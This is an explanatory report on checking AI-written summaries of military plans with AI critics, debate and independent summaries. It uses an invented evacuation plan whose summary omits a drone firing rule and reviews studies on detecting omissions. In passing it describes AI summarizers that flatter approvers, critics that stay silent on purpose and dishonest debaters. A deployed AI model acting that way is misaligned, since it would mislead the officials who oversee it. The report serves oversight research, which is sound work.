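# Checking AI summaries of military plans with AI critics, debate and second summaries

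## What an official approves when an AI summarizes the plan

A military plan sets out who is to do what, where, when and with which resources to reach an objective. Staff officers write it, and a commander or a civilian official authorizes it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now draft such plans in seconds, at a length that a busy official will not read, so the official reads a summary instead. When a model also writes the summary, the official depends on AI for both the plan and the account of it. In this report, that official is the approver, and the model that writes the summary is the summarizer.

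An approver could always read the whole plan, or have a trusted officer read it, but AI tools can write plans much faster than people can read them. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three options for an attack, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). If an officer needs five minutes to read one option properly, reading all ten would take 50 minutes.

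Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate on their own. Several of these methods use other AI models to check the first one, and an official approving a plan could in principle use them to check its summary.

### How a draft reaches the approver

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out the usual order of work. The staff analyzes the mission, develops courses of action (alternative outlines of how to carry it out), tests them, often by wargaming, and compares them. The commander chooses one, and the staff then develops it into a full operation plan, which needs separate approval. Because the staff adds the detail between these two decisions, a commander who remembers the briefing on the chosen course of action may not know about a provision added a week later.

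Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose automating nearly all of this in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. Their system, for which they report no test results, would read the higher headquarters' order, extract the tasks, generate courses of action, run them through simulated battles and recommend the best. The commander would see the predicted outcomes and an explanation of how the system reached them. The same system that wrote the plan would also condense the simulation results before they reached the commander's screen.

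COA-GPT, a planning assistant from the US Army's research laboratory, is a working example of that step. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave its language model excerpts of military doctrine, a mission, a terrain description and a list of friendly and hostile units. The model returned a structured file with a name for the plan, a short overview and one command for every friendly unit. The software turned this file into a map with arrows and a concise mission summary, and human evaluators looked at those and typed corrections. After they approved, the simulated units (in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II) carried out the commands in the file. Each unit kept to its opening command until the battle ended or a new plan arrived.

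The evaluators therefore approved one thing and the units executed another. The two will usually agree, but nothing guarantees it. In the template that Goecks and Waytowich put in the model's instructions, for example, an entry for an aviation unit contains a command with the identification number of the mechanized infantry unit listed just above it. The slip probably did no harm, but a reviewer who trusted the label would have missed it.

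### Drafting systems in 2026

The Army was still developing COA-GPT in the summer of 2026. Soldiers worked with it at Fort Irwin in July, during the Army's largest experimental exercise. DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls COA-GPT an experimental platform and quotes its program manager as saying the Army is not replacing soldiers with AI. COA-GPT's parts are now easy to swap, so the details from 2024 may be out of date.

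The most quoted figures on AI planning come from the third event in the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming series, held in Las Vegas in autumn 2025 at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis. Six companies and one in-house team brought planning tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. The Air Force published results in January 2026. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute and that evaluators rated 97 percent of the best tool's output "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options passed.

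War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, qualifies the comparison in two ways. The 97 percent was one vendor's result, and that vendor had normalized the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before running its software on the problem. The event was also a two-week sprint, far from a deployment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives reasons to discount the human score as well. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, told the outlet that the organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. He also said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in his team's framework.

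The 97 percent is also weak evidence about the kind of mistake that had caused concern a few months earlier. In the previous sprint, the AI tools had produced plans with subtle faults. A general gave Breaking Defense the example of failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. In the third sprint, Henley explains, the simulation could not fully include weather, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The series has continued, but ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes workload measurements and better integration between services, and gives no new viability rate.

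Agent Network is further along than either of these. The Pentagon launched it in June 2026, with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and South America as partners. Its software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. They turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement adds that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will also recommend courses of action.

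"Clearly presented options" are summaries, and a commander who decides within seconds has seen only those summaries, not the reasoning or raw intelligence behind them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official from outside the program says that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge, and expects that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

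People still state the commander's intent, prepare the data, choose among the options, decide how much risk to accept and repair the drafts. One operator at the Las Vegas sprint told Henley that some of the output was "80% solutions", a foundation to build on. War on the Rocks recounts that experienced operators there had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen likewise leaves people to verify recommendations and to take over if networks fail. An approver further up the chain who has only a one-page summary to sign cannot do this repair work, because it requires access to the plan itself.

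There is little direct evidence on how good these summaries are. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model performed well when asked to summarize a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. This is an impression from three documents, without the error rate an approver would need.

### An invented example: the port evacuation

In an invented example, a government orders the evacuation of civilians from a port, and a model drafts a 40-step plan covering berths, buses, medical tents, fuel and the escort of the ships. Step 27 lets escort drones fire on any vessel that does not answer a hail within 60 seconds. The one-page summary covers the use of force in a single sentence, which states that escorts "respond to threats under standing rules". The official reads this page and approves the plan.

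By signing, the official authorizes all 40 steps of the plan. At sea, the drones will follow step 27, not the sentence in the summary. Under that step, a fishing boat with a dead radio has one minute, as does a launch full of people trying to reach the evacuation ships.

A person can read all forty steps, so the example is easy to follow, but a real plan would be harder to check. In a plan with hundreds of pages of annexes, step 27 might be one line in a table.

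### Fidelity and soundness

An AI summary can lack fidelity, meaning that it misstates the plan or leaves out something that matters. Separately, the plan itself can lack soundness, meaning that it is unlawful, unworkable or out of line with the orders it is based on.

The port summary fails on fidelity because a reader would not learn of the 60-second rule from it. Step 27 very likely fails on soundness as well, since silence is poor evidence of hostile intent in a harbor full of frightened civilians. But either failure can occur without the other. If the summary had read "Escort drones will fire on any vessel that does not answer a hail within 60 seconds," it would have been faithful, but the plan would be no sounder. If step 27 had instead required a human officer to confirm hostile intent before any shot, and the summary had said that escorts would hold their fire throughout, the summary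 would be false even though the plan might be sound.

An approver can learn little about the plan's soundness from a check on the summary's fidelity, or the reverse. A model that compares the summary with the plan line by line can confirm that the summary is faithful and still pass an unlawful order, if the summary reports the order accurately. The approver then at least has the chance to object. Besides the two documents, a check on soundness needs the law, the orders from above, the state of the fuel stocks and some knowledge of how small boats behave.

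Published measurements cover only part of soundness. War on the Rocks reads "viable and tactically valid", the rating used in the Las Vegas results, to mean roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan could earn that rating and still break the rules of engagement. Park and colleagues propose a system that would rank courses of action by criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, but their examples don't include lawfulness. The Las Vegas evaluators scored courses of action, and nobody published a score for fidelity, meaning how well a summary of one matched the original.

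### Four faults of a summary

Failures of fidelity take four main forms, and step 27 can illustrate each.

A false statement contradicts the plan, as "Escorts fire only when fired upon" would. This is the easiest fault to prove, because a checker can put the sentence next to the step it contradicts.

An omission leaves out something that would have mattered to the approver, as the actual port summary does. One could perhaps defend its wording by arguing that a silent vessel counts as a threat and that the plan's own rules are the standing ones. But if the standing rules require evidence of hostile intent, the sentence is false as well. Omissions are hard to catch because the approver has no suspicious sentence to look up, and because every summary omits nearly everything. A checker must therefore judge which missing details would have changed the decision or at least prompted a question.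 The firing rule plainly qualifies and the bus company's number does not, but two competent officers might disagree about many details in between.

A summary shows unwarranted certainty when it presents a guess as a fact. For example, a plan might assume that small craft in the area carry working radios, and note that nobody has tested this. A summary which states that hailing "will separate hostile vessels from civilian ones" leaves out that doubt. A reader who compares the two quickly may miss the difference, because every noun in the summary's sentence comes from the plan.

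A summary can mislead by emphasis if every fact in it is correct but the facts are arranged so that the approver overlooks the important one. For example, it might have three paragraphs on medical tents and bus timetables, with the 60-second limit mentioned only in a subordinate clause of the last sentence. A checker can object only to the proportions, because the summary contains no errors, and the approver may reasonably reply that the information was there.

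War on the Rocks describes a related worry about plans: as models improve, their more coherent output can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. The same is true of summaries, perhaps more so, because a fluent summary doesn't prompt the approver to take a second look at the plan the way a clumsy one does.

### Three checks, and one that does not count

A critic is a model asked to point out flaws in the summary or the plan. The judge decides after reading the critic's points or the arguments of several models. The judge is a person or a weaker model in experiments, but would be the approver in practice. To learn whether a check works, testers often use a planted flaw, an error they put into a text on purpose. For example, a tester could take a sound version of the port plan, insert step 27, leave it out of the summary and count how often a critic reports it.

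Three checks build on these roles. In the simplest, a critic reads the plan and the summary and lists the summary's faults for the approver. In debate, two models argue before the judge over whether the summary is right, and each is rewarded for winning. With second summaries, models from different developers summarize the plan separately, and the approver looks into where the summaries disagree.

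A simpler idea is to ask the summarizer whether its own summary is accurate. Goecks and Waytowich did something close to this for plans in COA-GPT, where they instructed the model to explain, in the overview of each course of action, why that course was feasible, acceptable and suitable. The model was therefore told to argue that each plan had these qualities, not to judge whether it did, and a language model can write a plausible case for a bad plan as easily as for a good one.

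A check is worth something to the approver only if its result depends on whether a fault is there. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say that one summary in ten has a serious fault, and that the summarizer vouches for 99 percent of its good summaries and 98 percent of its faulty ones. Among all summaries that it vouches for, the share with a serious fault is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.98}{0.10 \times 0.98 + 0.90 \times 0.99} \approx 0.099,$$

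or 9.9 percent, against 10 percent before anyone asked. A separate checker that passed 90 percent of the good summaries and only 30 percent of the faulty ones would bring the share down to about 3.6 percent among those it passed. It would also raise false alarms on a tenth of the good ones, which costs the approver time.

A summarizer's endorsement tends to resemble the first case because whatever caused the fault is still present. If the model left out step 27 because it classified the step as routine, it will probably do so again. If its training rewarded summaries that officials sign without questions, the same training favors an answer that reassures them. A second pass is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and catches some slips, such as a wrong date or a transposed figure, but the approver should not treat the result as independent evidence. A fresh copy of the same model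 used as a critic has much the same problem, since it has the same training and may well classify step 27 as routine too.

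## AI-written critiques and the planted-flaw test

A critic of the port summary might object that it leaves out the firing rule in step 27. The approver then compares step 27 with the summary and decides whether the objection is correct.

For this to help, four things have to be true:

1. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.
2. The critic can find the flaw.
3. The critic will state the flaw in words.
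4. The approver can tell a valid objection from an invalid one.

If the critic misses a flaw or doesn't state it, the approver may take the short list of objections as a sign that the summary is good. If the approver can't tell which objections are valid, they may ignore a valid one or delay a good plan over an invalid one.

Planted flaws let testers check these premises. One lasting weakness of the method is that flaws invented by testers may differ from those a summarizer produces on its own.

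### The 2022 experiment with summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried the method on summaries. They trained a language model on human-written examples of two tasks: summarizing a single aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and pointing out flaws in such a summary. The main experiment used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 English words.

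Paid labelers then tried to list every flaw in three kinds of summaries. The model wrote one kind. A person wrote the other two, which were honest summaries and misleading ones, and recorded the deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw in each misleading summary. For each passage, three labelers worked without critiques, one on each kind of summary. Three others saw up to eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The labelers had no time limit and read only as much of the passage as they needed.

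Labelers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent without them, each with a standard error of about five points. Labelers might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each objection was valid. They accepted 71 percent of the objections from labelers who had critiques and 73 percent from those who did not. The critiques therefore led labelers to report more flaws with hardly any loss of accuracy, raising the number of valid objections per summary from 0.62 to 0.96.

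On the model's own summaries, labelers with help criticized 78 percent and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while labelers without help criticized 54 percent and gave an average of 5.6. This is weaker evidence because nobody had an answer key for these summaries, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some objections were nitpicks.

Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, which is encouraging for the port example, where the fault is an omission. But each summary in the experiment answered a narrow question, and that question determined what the summary ought to cover. A critic of a one-page summary of a 40-step plan has no such question to check the summary against.

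The critic and the summarizer were also the same model. The critiques still helped, so a model told to find fault can raise useful objections even to its own text. However, people wrote the planted flaws, so the 45 percent is weak evidence about flaws that come from the model's own blind spots, such as mistaking step 27 for a routine one. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took them around ten minutes at most.

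### Confirming an objection

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives a precise form to the idea that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. It defines a critique as a claim $c$ together with a witness $w$, meaning the evidence that lets someone check the claim. For a question $q$, an answer $a$, a verifier $V$ and a budget of effort $B$, the critique is valid if

$$\operatorname{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) = \text{UPHELD}.$$

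In the port example, the summary takes the place of the answer and the approver is the verifier. Whether an objection is valid in this sense depends on how much time the approver has. "Step 27 lets drones fire after 60 seconds, and the summary omits this" points to evidence the approver can check in a minute. "The plan underestimates how long families will take to board" may be just as true, but the approver would need data or a rehearsal to confirm it, so an approver with ten minutes can only pass it on.

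A critic's claim that something is missing is easier to check when it concerns the summary than when it concerns the plan. An approver can confirm that the summary omits a rule by reading the one-page summary and the step of the plan that contains the rule. Confirming that the plan itself lacks something, such as a procedure for boats without radios, requires reading the whole plan.

AI reviewers often say something is missing from a paper that contains it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some by people and some by AI, of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists also wrote 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and 37 of these described this mistake. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution had not corrected a known bias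 in climate models. The expert replied that lines 489 to 496 described the correction.

Kim and colleagues blame the length of the material. When an AI reviewer has read more than it can hold at once, it summarizes what it has read and continues from that summary, losing details. A critic of a long plan may therefore be working from its own summary of the plan.

### What critics find and miss

By 2024, AI critics could outdo some paid reviewers at finding bugs in short pieces of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT from OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug. They were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT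 to write critiques that would rank highly. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for second reviewers who saw no critiques. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some reviewers. But an approver with twenty summaries to sign would benefit from knowing which ones deserve a second look.

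The study used short code samples and did not cover bugs spread over many lines. But faults in a plan are often spread out. To see what is wrong with step 27, for example, a critic may have to connect it with an annex's untested assumption about radios.

Recent tests have used scientific papers, which are closer to a plan in length. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system, which ran on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6 percent of the errors. It read each paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. It caught 85 percent of faults in experimental design or analysis and 83 percent of false claims, but only 47 percent of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or an altered number. A wrong digit in a plan's grid reference or time limit is probably most like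 these small changes.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy, so he made harder ones by deleting text as well as altering it. The best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. An AI model did the scoring and Litvak spot-checked it, so the exact counts may be slightly off.

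Litvak's systems saw only the edited papers. Giving a critic the original text to compare against helps less than one would expect. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts deleted, and had them name the missing parts. The models did poorly, although a simple program can solve the task. Finding omissions in a summary is harder still, because a summary rewords the source and is meant to leave most of it out.

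Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on clinical notes. As with the port summary, a model condenses a long source, in this case the transcript of a medical consultation, and a professional signs the result. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error, and each checker read the transcript and assessed both notes. They then computed how often the checker rated the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

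In practice, a checker sees one note without a corrected copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best of the versions that graded notes on a scale flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the notes without one. Rewording the question or asking it eight times made little difference.

Breaking the task into two steps did help. The checker first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model can answer "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" from the text, but that "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. One version caught 24.6 percent of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7 percent of correct notes. Another caught 36.9 percent, with false alarms on 6.2 percent.

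These figures are still low, but they may understate what a critic can do today. Fox and colleagues ran the basic checkers on low-cost settings, without extended reasoning, and a model from another developer caught about 20 percent of omissions with few false alarms even without the list of facts. But a clinical note should contain most of the important facts, so a missing one stands out on such a list. A one-page summary of a long plan leaves out hundreds of facts, and a critic that lists them all still leaves the approver with too much to read.

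People and AI reviewers tend to notice different things. In the paper reviews that Nguyen and colleagues compared, people wrote 39 percent of all comments but 80 percent of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether its idea was new. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of a paper addressed by 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46 percent of cases. The experts complained most often that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that research groups at CERN routinely keep internal. An AI critic of military plans could likewise object to ordinary practice or miss departures from it.

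AI reviewers also find problems that people miss. In the same study, no human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and 82 percent of those were correct. The AI reviewers were especially good at tedious work. One expert praised an AI reviewer for checking a paper's equations against its source code, which the expert rarely did because it took too long. Checking a plan's annexes is similarly tedious. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 proposed code changes. ChatGPT made only 10 percent of the points the humans made, but about 40 percent of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. An AI critic therefore adds to a staff officer's review but is a poor replacement for it.

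A second AI critic adds less variety than a second human critic would. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point in 21 percent of pairs when both reviewers were AIs, and in 3 percent when both were human.

### Flaws that a model recognizes but does not state

A model can sometimes tell that a text is flawed without being able to explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model choose between two of its own summaries in two ways.

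To measure recognition, the model rated each summary for the probability that it contained a flaw. The rating came from the probabilities that the model gave to the words "yes" and "no":

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}]+\Pr[\text{No}]}.$$

The researchers kept the summary with the lower rating. To measure articulation, they had the model critique each summary, had people judge how severe the criticized flaws were, and kept the summary with the less severe flaws. If the ratings lead to better choices than the critiques, the model must have detected something that it didn't include in its critiques.

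For summaries, the ratings did lead to better choices, and the gap was about the same in larger and smaller models. The gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but it was reversed for addition problems and reading-comprehension questions. The gap may not always reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues note that a model could recognize a careless labeler's writing style and rate the text accordingly, without finding any particular error.

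The models in that experiment are old, but there is newer evidence of something similar. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. On grade-school problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 left the error uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent of cases. A small Qwen model did so in 43 percent, so the rate of open correction varies between models.

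Nobody had asked these models to report errors, and a model with instructions to criticize might have mentioned the bad sum. Phan and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied the silent corrections, and strengthening it made the models better at detecting mistakes. Better training or tools might therefore close part of the gap. In the meantime, an approver could ask for the critic's overall probability of a serious flaw along with its objections. A high probability with no serious objection attached would be a reason to have someone read the plan. (A critic might also keep quiet on purpose, which is a different problem with different remedies.)

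Critics can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most oversight experiments record only whether the judge correctly rejects a flawed answer, not whether the judge has found the flaw. Its five datasets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked where it went wrong. On some of the datasets, experts outperformed the best models of early 2025. In the port example, if a critic rejects the summary because it omits the bus company's number, a simple count would record a success because the summary is faulty, but the approver would dismiss the objection and sign.

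### False and trivial objections

A critic can raise its chance of catching a flaw simply by making more objections. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs, but also contained more nitpicks and more bugs that did not exist. They built a search procedure to control this trade. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

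$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is a trained model's estimate of the critique's quality, $n$ is the number of passages it comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting that the researchers choose. A high $\lambda$ favors long critiques, which catch more and invent more. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for their purpose. When contractors edited the critic's output, the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and contained fewer invented ones, though still more than critiques by people working without help.

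The share of flaws a critic catches means little without its rate of false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports both for an AI auditor that reviews code written by another company's model. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 30 percent of defective programs and 16 percent of correct ones. On a smaller set, adding a sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of defective programs it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, although that increase may be due to chance.

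In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor read scientific code that carried out one step of a larger problem. It flagged 69 percent of the correct programs, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to name the step, the auditor flagged 36 percent of the correct programs, but the share of defective programs it flagged also fell, from 88 to 73 percent. A critic of a plan summary could similarly object that a one-page summary does not include all 40 steps of a plan, unless its instructions explain what the summary is for.

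How well readers sort good objections from bad ones depends on what they can check. The labelers in the 2022 experiment did well, but they had the passage in front of them and as much time as they wanted. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts judged 82 to 86 percent of the AI reviewers' criticisms to be correct, depending on the model, against 92 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant, and GPT-5.2 scored 60 percent on a combined standard of correctness, significance and evidence, against 48 percent for the best human reviewer. But when two experts rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86 percent of the time and on how significant it was only 60 percent. An approver who is not a specialist is unlikely to judge criticisms more reliably than these experts did.

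Ordinary users have similar complaints. Nguyen and colleagues put their review system online, and users gave its comments 407 positive and 283 negative votes. About 71 percent of the negative votes went to false objections, trivial ones and unreasonable requests for detail. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence tried out AI reviews at full scale, and participants in a survey with 5,834 responses preferred them to human reviews on several criteria. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the report on this trial, lists excessive length and poor ranking of issues by importance among the AI reviews' weaknesses. Poor ranking may be the more serious problem for an approver, who might read only the top three objections.

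People may also use such help poorly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Participants were told that the model was usually right, but not always. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no difference overall but improved accuracy where the model was wrong. In the other study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An approver who has just read a fluent summary may likewise look for reasons to dismiss a critique of it.

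When people see an automated review may also matter. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found in an experiment that code reviewers who started from an automated review caught no more planted issues than those who worked alone. It suggests showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. An approver could follow this advice with little effort by writing down a few questions about the summary before opening the critique. Replacing the human reader with a weaker AI model does not remove the difficulty, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that such judges' own reasoning sometimes leads them to reject a correct answer.

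### Step 27 with and without the plan

Suppose first that the critic has both the full port plan and the summary. If it is told only to say what is missing, the results on clinical notes suggest that it could easily miss step 27. The summary's sentence that escorts "respond to threats under standing rules" makes a miss more likely, because it touches on the missing subject. The best basic checker that Fox and colleagues tested scored 0.69 on omissions when the fact had disappeared from the note completely, 0.61 when a fragment remained and 0.53 when the note restated it elsewhere.

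The critic would have a better chance with a narrower task. It could first list every step that authorizes force, puts civilians at risk or departs from standing orders, and then check whether the summary reports each one. For step 27, it would check whether the summary states that drones may fire on a vessel that has not answered within 60 seconds. The summary clearly does not. The critic could then quote the step beside the summary's sentence so that the approver could confirm the omission in a minute.

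The same critic could also question whether the step is sound, for example by pointing out that a fishing boat's radio may be dead. The approver can weigh that point with ordinary knowledge. It is harder to judge whether step 27 breaks the standing rules, and the critic can't do that unless it is given the rules and they are clear. In Dong's tests on code, the first auditors missed 57 defective programs entirely, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of them the specification left open what the program should do.

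The objection about step 27 also has to stand out from the others. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. If the comment about the firing rule is 38th on a list that long, below remarks on bus timetables, the approver may never reach it.

Now suppose that the critic sees only the summary, so it cannot know that step 27 exists. A good critic might still notice that the sentence on force is vague, and ask which standing rules apply, what counts as a threat and whether a person must approve each shot. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* allows for objections that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to verify it. An approver who puts the critic's questions to an officer with access to the plan would probably learn about the 60-second limit.

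But the critique alone can't show whether the plan contains such a rule. A different version of the plan could require a human officer to confirm hostile intent before any shot and still have an identical summary. A critic that saw only the summary would have the same grounds to object to either version.

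## The rules of AI debate and what has been proved about them

A critic's objection may be wrong, so a debate gives the summarizer a turn to answer it. The critic then replies, and they continue until the approver can settle the matter by checking something small.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, defined the game by five rules:

1. Two models see the same question.
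2. Each model states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model won.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to choose the model that gave the most useful true information. The method then depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether this is true.

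### How debate differs from critique and from discussion

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two models, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

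A single critique ends with the critic's objection, which in the port example is that the summary leaves out the 60-second rule. The summarizer could reply that a silent vessel counts as a threat, so the sentence about "standing rules" already covers step 27. An approver who thinks of this reply on their own may drop the objection. In a debate, the critic can answer the reply by quoting what the standing rules require before anyone fires.

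The rewards differ too. A critic that only lists objections may not be penalized for adding ten trivial ones, but a debater risks losing if it wastes its few statements on trivia or makes an objection that its opponent can refute.

Debate also differs from procedures in which several models discuss a question until they agree. Models with similar training may agree on the same mistake, and the approver would see only the consensus. In debate, a model that abandons its answer during the debate loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they designed it for trained debaters that already use their best arguments. They also considered rewarding both models for honesty, but saw that the models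 could then tell the same consistent lie, since nobody has an independent measure of honesty.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies that use. A model trained this way could later answer questions without a debate, whereas an approver would hold a debate about a particular summary before signing.

### Narrowing the dispute to step 27

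A debate can settle a question about something very large because each round narrows the dispute to a fraction of what remained. Irving and colleagues show this with the number of primes up to some large number $x$. The debater defending a count states the total up to $x$ and the total up to $x/2$, which together imply a count for each half. If the overall count is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent says which. The defender then splits that half, and so on until the dispute concerns a single number. The judge has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds.

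The port plan is much smaller. Suppose the summarizer defends the claim, implied by its summary, that every step authorizing force follows the standing rules. The critic picks steps 21 to 40 as the half with the error, then 21 to 30, 26 to 30, 26 and 27, and finally step 27. After these five choices, the approver reads that one step in the plan.

If the approver still can't tell who is right, the debate about that step continues. The summarizer says that silence counts as hostile intent. The critic replies that the paragraph on hostile intent in the standing rules requires more than silence. The approver reads that paragraph. In total, the approver has read one step of the plan, one paragraph of the rules and a dozen short statements.

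The approver has to read step 27 in the plan itself, because a debater could misquote it. Irving and colleagues illustrate the general point with a coin toss. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether the coin landed heads if the judge cannot see it. The debaters must also commit to their answers at the start. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, the dishonest side won more often when it could change its answer during the debate.

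A critic that has found step 27 could name it at once, because the plan is already a numbered list. Halving is more useful for a claim that doesn't come with such a list, such as the predicted result of a long simulation. If a wargame of the evacuation runs for a million time steps, the defender states the situation at the end and at the midpoint, and 20 rounds of halving reduce the dispute to a single time step.

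But this works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, a dishonest defender can choose how each chance event turns out. It could have every bus arrive on time and every engine start, so that each event is plausible alone but the whole sequence would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. It matters for military plans because wargames usually include chance.

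### The PSPACE theorem and optimal play

To find out how far a weak judge can get with debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The defender can win a debate about question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

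In words, the defender has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever the opponent replies ($x_1$), the defender has an answer ($x_2$), and so on until the judge accepts.

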